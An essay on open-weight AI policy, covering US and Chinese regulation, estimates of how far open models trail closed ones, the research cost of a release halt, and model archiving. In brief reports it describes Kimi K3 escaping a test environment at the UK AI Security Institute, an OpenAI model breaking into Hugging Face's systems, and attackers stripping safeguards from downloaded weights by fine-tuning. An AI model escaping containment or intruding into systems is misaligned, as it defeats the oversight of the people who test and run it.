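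OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling their models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training rival models on the answers. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies' terms of service forbid competitors from doing it to theirs. China denies that its developers have done anything unfair.

Congress had taken up the issue in the spring with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models in this way and consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* mentions two tools, the Commerce Department's blacklist and the president's emergency economic powers. The blacklist mainly limits what Americans may supply to a company, so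 it would not normally stop a university from downloading that company's weights. Emergency powers can forbid dealings with a company altogether. It is legally unclear whether a free download counts as a dealing, and a cautious university might stop downloading the company's models before that is settled.

Much of the American technology industry opposed a ban on open models. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter saying that a ban would act as a tax on American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept the models. Nearly half of the founders in a Y Combinator survey were using open-weight models in their products. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published their own letter. These companies had money at stake, since many of them sell chips or cloud services to people who run free models. The Atlantic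 Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes both letters and argues that regulators should punish harmful conduct instead of prohibiting code.

Anthropic did not sign the large companies' letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never supported a ban, but he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others accused Anthropic of lobbying against cheaper competitors, which Amodei denied. Anthropic sells closed models, but that doesn't make his argument about safeguards wrong.

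According to Mozilla, the US government decided against a ban that summer. On 1 September, Congress then advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. According to the newspaper, the bill would leave people free to use Chinese models. Even so, an official warning might be enough to make a university or a funder avoid them.

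Two House committees reported in November that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had received 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter in August, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees also warned of growing security risks. Uren (2026), who summarises the report in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this warning vague because the committees say mainly that ordinary tests might miss the problems. He agrees with them that the United States should build up its own open-weight models, which would also give researchers another supplier.

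### When researchers may not use weights they can download

A government can stop public researchers from using a model without banning it for everyone. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and the state of Texas barred DeepSeek from government devices. The rules mainly addressed the risk that DeepSeek's app would send data to China, which does not arise when a university runs the weights on its own disconnected machines. But a rule that names only the company may cover the weights as well as the app, and a public university's computers may count as government devices.

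Governments could restrict models even more simply through research funding. They fund most of the AI papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify a type of funder, so an agency that refused to fund work on Chinese models would affect a large share of public research. A national computing centre could have the same effect by banning those models from its machines. Companies would keep using them, so the restriction would mostly affect the people with the least money to replace the models.

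Any such rule would also have to define a Chinese model. Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Researchers would face this question constantly because many of the models they share are derivatives of Qwen. A strict definition would rule out much American and European work, while a loose one would let a laboratory avoid the ban by fine-tuning the model first.

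Researchers who switched to closed models could still face government restrictions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A lasting restriction like this would be a serious problem for university groups, many of which include foreign students. These groups could still use open-weight models they had already downloaded.

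### The argument from misuse

The best case for restricting weights starts from the fact that they cannot be recalled once published. A company that discovers criminals using its closed model can close their accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this after publishing the weights, because the copies are on other people's machines, where it cannot see how they are used. A dangerous ability discovered a year after release would remain in every existing copy.

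Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Researchers weakened those of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a little fine-tuning, but OpenAI could monitor what its customers were training. An attacker with downloaded weights can use LoRA to do the same in private for very little money. Chinese models may need even less work. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which they were far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

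These worries have become more concrete as the models have improved. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not attack anyone. If models become able to help with biological weapons, a single bad release could do far more harm than a delay would do to research, and a government could not undo the release afterwards. A government could therefore reasonably restrict a release before anyone had proof of harm.

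The usual reply is that governments should look at marginal risk, the extra harm people could do with the new weights beyond what they can already do. CrowdStrike's finding shows that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show what they would have done without DeepSeek's models. They might have used another open model, or a closed one under a false name. A new 27-billion-parameter model that is weaker than Kimi K3 at writing attacks adds very little risk, because attackers can already download Kimi K3. The first open model that can reliably break into well-defended networks would add a lot.

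Defenders also use open weights, so a fair comparison has to include the harm this prevents. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using models hosted by other companies, but those models blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

A marginal-risk standard can miss danger that builds up over many releases. If ten companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes, but attackers end up with a much more dangerous model. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of 2025. The evaluator should remove the model's safeguards before testing, since an attacker would.

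On this view, governments should require the most thorough tests for models that would noticeably extend what people can do with open weights, and ask little of a university that publishes a small fine-tuned model. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would fit if it made that distinction. China's three thresholds fit less well, because training compute, size and popularity only roughly indicate danger. A small model could need a licence because many people use it, while a more dangerous one might fall below all three thresholds, though the separate entries on cyberattacks might cover it.

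The misuse argument also supports controls on releasing weights much more than bans on using them. Once a model is public, criminals will download it even if universities are banned from running it, and the ban stops researchers from finding the model's weaknesses and working out how to defend against its misuse.

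## What research loses when releases lag, stop or become too large to run

A company or a government can harm research without ending open releases altogether. If weights come out a few months after closed models of similar ability, most projects lose little, but a halt in releases would do more damage every month it lasted. Models can also be too large for researchers to use, since few university groups can run one that needs eighteen GPUs.

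### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The four-month gap that Mozilla cites comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated a closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

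The 5% rule favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The difference is small and the margins of error are wide, so the two may well count as level under the rule. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Even six months may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

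Private tests can greatly change the estimate of how far a model lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about two months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, almost as high as GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

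CAISI combines such results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. Tasks that every strong model solves reveal little about the differences between those models, so the estimate depends heavily on harder tasks.

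The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models on cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model with the necessary cyber skills may also get stuck because it cannot sustain a long plan.

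CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Mozilla used data from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It puts the doubling time for task length at 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one should manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, which no other estimate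 here supports. Mozilla describes the calculation as simplified, and it is better treated as a rough measure of the present gap than as a forecast.

| Estimate | Evidence | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
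| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, but some comes from when the lag is measured. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag when an open model is new. Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when the best open model is aging and has no successor. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tests when it came out in mid-June, it was more than five months behind by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in late July.

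The estimates also differ on the trend. Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in 2026, while AISI's cyber lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then fell. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for planning research.

A lag in months also describes only the abilities that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says it cannot predict from its results for open models whether later ones will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 did not repeat them in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment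 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models.

### The age of the model behind a published finding

Release lag is only part of the delay between a new ability and a published study of it. Suppose a group chooses the best open-weight model available, works for nine months, and waits another six for peer review and publication. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, the paper describes abilities that closed models reached 19 months before publication. Posting a preprint would cut this to 13 months.

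The true delay is longer because most researchers do not choose the newest model. For papers from 2019 to 2024, Trišović and colleagues measured the time from a model's release to the publication of a paper that used it. It averaged 3.3 years in linguistics, 4.9 in computer science and 6.1 in materials science. These figures overstate the age of the language models in use because they include old image classifiers that still work well. But linguistics relies mainly on language models, and half of its cases fell between two and four years.

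With models that old, a somewhat longer release lag would make little difference. If the lag doubled from four months to eight, the average linguistics paper would go from about 3.6 years behind the frontier to about four. Only groups that start work on a new model within weeks of its release would notice the change.

### After a halt

If companies stopped releasing weights, researchers would still have the models they had already downloaded but would get no new ones. Closed models would keep improving, so the lag between the two would grow by one month each month.

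The ECI gives a rough idea of the scale. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was 5 points behind the best closed one on 1 September 2026. Suppose open releases stopped on that day and the frontier went on rising by 14 points a year. After t years,

gap = 5 + 14t

so the gap would be 33 points after two years. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 has 126 points and GPT-5.5 has 158, a difference of 32. Researchers would then be about as far behind as somebody who still had only GPT-4 when GPT-5.5 came out.

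This extrapolation assumes that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. It rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or 13 a year, but progress could slow down or speed up. Researchers could narrow the gap a little by training the models they had further or connecting them to better tools. Without further training or a search engine, the models would lack information about events, scientific results and software from after their training.

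If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, published papers would not show the damage at first. With 15 months between choosing a model and publishing the results, papers from the first year after the halt would describe models chosen before it.

| Months after the halt | Gap in ECI points | Lag of the newest weights, in months | Lag of a newly published finding, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
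| 0 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| 12 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 18 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| 24 | 33 | 28 | 28 |

The last column is for a group that always chooses the newest model. Its values stay flat for 15 months and then rise by one month each month. A research funder that waited for papers to look dated would therefore react more than a year late, and training a replacement model would take more time.

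### The wait after GPT-3

Something like a halt in open releases has happened before, at least for the largest models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights of any version, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, released GPT-J in June 2021. With 6 billion parameters, it was comparable to one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 and 29 times smaller than the full model. According to Epoch AI's table, Meta released OPT-175B, the first close match in size from a large company, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. An international research project released BLOOM that July.

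In the meantime, some researchers sent prompts to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at first had a waiting list. Others kept working with GPT-2, BERT and similar models whose weights they already had. Hu and colleagues could test LoRA on GPT-3 in 2021 because they worked at Microsoft, which had licensed the model. A university group could not have repeated that experiment, but the method also worked on GPT-2 and other models that anyone could download, so academics could adopt it and build on it.

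The amount of research lost to the wait is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the papers that researchers would have written with GPT-3's weights. Work on training methods evidently continued, but researchers studying abilities that appeared only in the largest models had to rely on the API or wait almost two years.

Later waits for comparable open-weight models were shorter. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 within about four months. The wait shrank because several companies wanted to release strong open-weight models, and it could lengthen again if they no longer want to.

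Volunteers and universities would also find it harder to fill the gap today. Epoch estimates that Meta used 4.3 × 10²³ operations to train OPT-175B and that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro, about 23 times as many. Even so, V4 Pro was well behind the best closed models.

### Models too large to run

Plenty of good releases are of little use to a laboratory that has nowhere to put them. The memory that a model's weights take up is

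memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, so a group needs 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills 54 gigabytes and fits on one of these GPUs. The table shows how much memory several models need at three levels of precision, with the number of 80-gigabyte GPUs in brackets.

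| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB (70) | 2.8 TB (35) | 1.4 TB (18) |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | 2 TB (25) | 1 TB (13) | 500 GB (7) |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB (21) | 816 GB (11) | 408 GB (6) |
| Qwen3.8, smaller version | 27 billion | 54 GB (1) | 27 GB (1) | 14 GB (1) |

These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The median paper in the study by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs, which could not hold any of the three large models even at 4 bits. Nvidia's newer H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but few university groups have ten.

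Lower precision saves memory but can change the model's behaviour. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. That check is enough for measuring general ability, but a researcher studying the exact values inside a model would need to check more carefully that the compressed copy behaves like the original.

Changing a large model is far harder than running it. Full fine-tuning takes about 8 bytes of memory per parameter, based on Solaiman and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, Kimi K3 would need 22.4 terabytes, or 280 GPUs, and the 27-billion-parameter model would need 216 gigabytes, or three GPUs. LoRA would reduce the memory needed for Kimi K3, but the group would still have to hold all the frozen weights.

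Research groups can prompt a large open model cheaply by renting access from a company that hosts it. AISI estimated that, at developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If one host withdraws a version of the model, another can offer it because the weights are open. A model's size therefore does little harm to research that needs only its answers, and mainly affects work that requires changing the model or looking inside it.

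Small releases therefore matter most to groups with little hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of at most a year earlier. For a group with one such card, the lag may therefore be up to a year instead of four months, and a paper that takes another 15 months may describe abilities that are more than two years old. If companies stopped releasing small models but kept releasing very large ones, Epoch's reported average lag would stay the same, but these groups would be in much the same position as if all releases had stopped.

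### How small models depend on large ones

Many small models perform well partly because they were distilled from a larger model, called the teacher. A developer that has the teacher's weights can train the small model on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, as well as on its answers. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone.

Companies can still distil a closed "teacher" model into small open "students", such as Gemma and Muse Glimmer. If they keep releasing these, researchers can continue to get better small models after the flagships close. But researchers can't trace a student's odd behaviour back to a closed teacher, and the company decides how much of the teacher's ability to pass on.

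If companies stopped releasing small models, outsiders could make some from large models that are already public. By the 6ND rule, training a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of answers from a larger "teacher" model takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, that is about 110 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on eight GPUs, plus the compute needed to generate the answers. But outsiders would have to start from an existing small base model, since a billion tokens is thousands of times too few for pretraining. After a halt, both the base model and the teacher would age. A newer closed teacher would supply only text, and its terms of service might forbid training another model on it.

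Large open models may depend on closed ones too. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled", meaning partly trained on another model's outputs, and probably better on benchmarks than in practice. His best guess is that it was about six months behind the best closed models, and less far behind in post-training than in pretraining. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting software weaknesses. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to write such attacks, which would leave fewer examples to copy.

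Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to tell how much of an open model's quality comes from distillation. If the share is large, American companies could slow the progress of open models by making their own models harder to distill, and researchers would face a longer lag even if every Chinese company kept releasing weights.

### Which research suffers first

A halt in open-weight releases would immediately hurt safety research on the newest behaviour. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, outside researchers cannot look inside the model to find out how the ability works. They have to wait until an open model develops the same ability, which now usually takes several months. After a halt, they would wait indefinitely. AISI says that some safety research requires weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work.

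Testing through an API can fill some of the gap for groups with special access. For its comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards around the models switched off, so that refusals did not hide what they could do. Most university groups cannot get this access, and it does not let anyone examine the weights.

Other safety research would stay useful for longer, because people would keep using existing open models. This includes research on how easily users can remove a model's refusals and on harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

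Domain adaptation would probably suffer within a year or two. A chemistry group fine-tunes an open model partly to outperform the general models its colleagues could use instead. Fine-tuning was enough to beat GPT-4 in the Ohio State study, but it might not make up for a gap of 33 ECI points. Hospitals and other institutions that cannot send their data to an outside company would still need a model they could run themselves, even if it was mediocre.

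If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, interpretability research would suffer less at first, and some projects might even benefit. Groups would no longer have to retrain their sparse autoencoders every time the default model changed, and could build up detailed knowledge of a few old models. The harm would grow as closed models gained abilities or internal structures that the old ones lacked. Models too large to run affect interpretability more than any other field, because its experiments need access to internal states. Researchers do not yet agree on how far findings from small models hold for large ones, so switching to a smaller model may not answer the original question.

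Research on training methods would be the slowest to suffer. Researchers could still compare two algorithms on an old model, as they did when testing FlashAttention on GPT-2. They would have more trouble with methods for training stages or architectures that companies introduced after the halt. They would also have to accept the old models' peculiarities, including memorised test problems, although they would know about more of them.

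The lag also gives defenders what AISI describes as preparation time, when they can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Waiting a few extra months to release a model with dangerous new cyber skills could prevent serious harm and would set back most academic projects very little.

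## Cheaper protection than training a new model

Governments and universities can guard against some of these losses without pretraining a model. Their options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are to store copies of existing models, train those models further, arrange deeper access to closed models, and pay companies to release weights. None of these replaces a steady supply of new models, but storing copies is so cheap that there is little reason to delay it.

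### Archiving existing models

A researcher needs more than the weights to use an old model. The tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, has to match the one used in training, or ordinary text will reach the model as nonsense. A complete archive also keeps the configuration files, the code that runs the model, the chat template, and the licence as it stood on the day of download. It should publish a checksum for each file, a short fingerprint that users can check to confirm that their copy is unaltered. Checksums seem a sensible precaution after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

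A fairly generous archive would fit in about 77 terabytes:

| Contents | Storage |
|---|---|
| 100 models with 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits | 6.4 TB |
| 20 models with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits | 40 TB |
| 100 intermediate checkpoints of one fully open 32-billion-parameter model | 6.4 TB |
| 6 trillion tokens of training text, at about 4 bytes each | 24 TB |

Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists extra public storage at $12 per terabyte a month, so one copy would cost about $11,000 a year and three copies about $33,000. Solaiman and colleagues price a single H100 at about $25,000. Staff would probably cost more than the storage. Network traffic might too, since a thousand downloads of a two-terabyte model would transfer 2,000 terabytes.

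Archiving everything would be far more expensive. Chaumond (2026), a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in June that the site was on course to hold more than an exabyte, or a million terabytes, by the end of the year. Even at $10 per terabyte a month, a second copy would cost $120 million a year. A public archive would have to be selective, and base models should come first because researchers can adapt them in the most ways.

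Most researchers now rely on Hugging Face to store models. *Models Are Codes* (2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, 18 times as many as on the next largest site. Ai2 also distributes its fully open models there. Free accounts get public storage only on a "best-effort" basis.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December and still needed regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia could use the platform against its rivals. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to every model builder and every kind of chip.

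Nvidia is unlikely to delete large numbers of models, because free models help it sell processors. Tobias Mann raised a more plausible worry in The Register, summarised in Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face*, that Nvidia could keep the site formally open while giving its own products better documentation, earlier support and more prominent places. For archiving, American law may matter more than who owns the site. Hugging Face is an American company, so it might have to remove Chinese models if the US government restricted them. At least one copy should therefore be kept in another country.

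So far, developers have made the best-known removals. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns text into speech, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) announced that the company had removed the code because people had used it in ways Microsoft did not intend. The seven-billion-parameter weights were also gone from Hugging Face, according to a notice on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing Python software. The notice's author had saved copies of the code and weights, but put the backup weights on Hugging Face too, where the host could remove them with a single decision.

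Something similar happened to an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 and called this a planned retirement, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Volunteers uploaded it again within days or weeks, and their copy soon showed 2.36 million downloads. Popular models tend to survive this way, but a model that only three papers used may not. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that only 95 of 52,227 model repositories (0.2%) became unreachable during the study, and some owners may have just renamed theirs.

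An archive also needs a way to refuse or remove material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the creators of LAION-5B, a dataset behind many image generators, withdrew it after a Stanford study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. An automatic archive would have kept a copy of the dataset. Licensing is a smaller problem for most language models, since Apache 2.0 and MIT-style licences let anyone redistribute the files.

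Archiving open-weight models protects researchers from deletion and keeps old experiments repeatable. It doesn't reduce release lag or help laboratories run models too large for their GPUs. If companies stopped releasing new models, the archive would become outdated.

### Training old weights further

Continued pretraining can update an old model's knowledge or teach it a neglected language. It takes much less compute than training a new model because the 6ND rule applies only to the new tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 13,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, a sixtieth of the compute used in the original pretraining. A university cluster with 64 GPUs could do it in nine days.

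In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe experiments of this kind at Alibaba. They trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 100 billion more tokens, which by the same arithmetic takes about 1,700 GPU-hours. They trained one version on ordinary web text in many languages. For another, half the tokens were translated science and mathematics material, and it scored 76% on school mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 60% for the first version. Both had the same amount of extra training, so the 16-point difference comes from the choice of text. This comparison doesn't measure how much either version gained over the original model.

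The main danger is that a model loses skills that the new text does not exercise. Developers usually prevent this by mixing in some of the original training data, but outsiders don't have that data for most open-weight models and must guess at a substitute.

A more ambitious method, called upcycling, turns an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts. Jiang and colleagues started with Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model and went through these steps:

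1. They cut each feed-forward layer, the part that processes each token separately, into four slices.
2. They copied the slices until each layer had 256 experts, and replaced some of the numbers in the copies with random ones so that the experts could learn different things.
3. They added a router, a small component that sends each token to eight of the experts.
4. They trained the result on 5.1 trillion tokens.

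The slices also needed rescaling. A dense layer adds up all N slices at full strength, but the router gives the experts weights that sum to 1, which makes the output about N times too small. Each slice consists of three matrices, so Jiang and colleagues multiplied each matrix by N^(1/3), which makes the output roughly N times larger.

The finished model has 17.3 billion parameters but uses only 0.86 billion per token. Training it took about 2.6 × 10²² operations by the 6ND rule, or 18,000 GPU-hours, though sparse models usually run less efficiently than the rule assumes. In the developers' own tests, the version trained to follow instructions did better than competing models with 3 to 14 times as many active parameters. However, upcycling increased the memory needed for the 16-bit weights from about 1.2 gigabytes to 35, which still fits on one large GPU.

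It is less clear how much the old weights contributed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains why the Olmo developers do not upcycle. In an earlier experiment, researchers turned a one-billion-parameter OLMo model into a mixture of experts and compared it with a similar model trained from scratch. The upcycled model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was better by about 600 billion. Jiang and colleagues trained for more than eight times that long. They found that upcycling sped up learning, but their comparison covered only 100 billion tokens. The random changes they made to the copies may make the advantage last longer, but most of the final quality could have come from the new training data.

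*Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for reusing weights. The researchers expanded a 17-billion-parameter mixture of experts to 70 billion by duplicating its layers and experts and adding a little noise to the copied experts. With a dataset of a trillion tokens, the expanded model's average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. When they also counted the compute used to train the starting model, expansion was about as good as training from scratch, or slightly better. A company planning its whole budget should count that earlier compute, but a university that downloads the starting model can leave it out because somebody else has paid for it.

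Merging is cheaper still. In its simplest form, a researcher averages the weights of two models:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first model contributes. Merging takes almost no computing power, but usually works only when both models descend from the same base model. It can also remove the extra memory that upcycling requires. *UMM-RM* (2025) expands a dense model into experts, trains them, and merges them back into a single dense model. The merged model is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, so the paper doesn't show that the method would improve a general assistant. Merging can combine skills that different groups have already taught their models, but it is a poor way to add knowledge that none of those models has.

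### Whether further training can exceed the base model

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, an archived model has a ceiling that no amount of post-training will raise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

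pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and to make them lose some less common solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the student model could solve.

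In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model still outperformed the base model over many attempts. However, they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it can make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid solutions from base models.

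*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, suggests that earlier training runs were too short. The researchers trained a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already good, which included much of the mathematics. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or almost three months on eight GPUs.

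Long reinforcement learning runs can probably add some abilities, but the cheap runs that most university groups can afford mainly improve reliability. Neither side of the dispute has shown that reinforcement learning can keep an old base model up with newer generations. Distillation would work better, but it needs an up-to-date teacher model. Continued pretraining avoids the dispute because it gives the model new text to learn from.

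### Access to models that stay closed

Researchers could also study closed models without holding the weights. This is the only option here that would let them study the newest closed models during a halt. It also helps with models too large for researchers to run themselves, since somebody else provides the hardware.

| Form of access | Status in 2026 | Uses it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes | Prompting, and standard fine-tuning where the company offers it |
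| Models with safeguards switched off | Available to government testers such as CAISI | Prompting, especially tests of dangerous abilities |
| Remote access to internal states | The National Deep Inference Fabric offers it for open-weight models | Examination and some modification |
| Secure facility | A proposal for university research on leading closed models | Most uses that need weights, except benchmarking on the researcher's own hardware |

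API credits make experiments cheaper but give researchers no more control over the model. Fine-tuning is the only use of weights in the CSET study that an API can even partly replace, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

Remote access to a model's internals is more promising. A researcher sends the server a short program that runs a sentence through the model, saves the numbers at one layer, replaces some of them with numbers computed from another sentence, and returns the probabilities of the next token. The weights never leave the server. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, already works this way. A company could in principle offer the same access to a closed model, but no company is publicly known to do so for university researchers in general.

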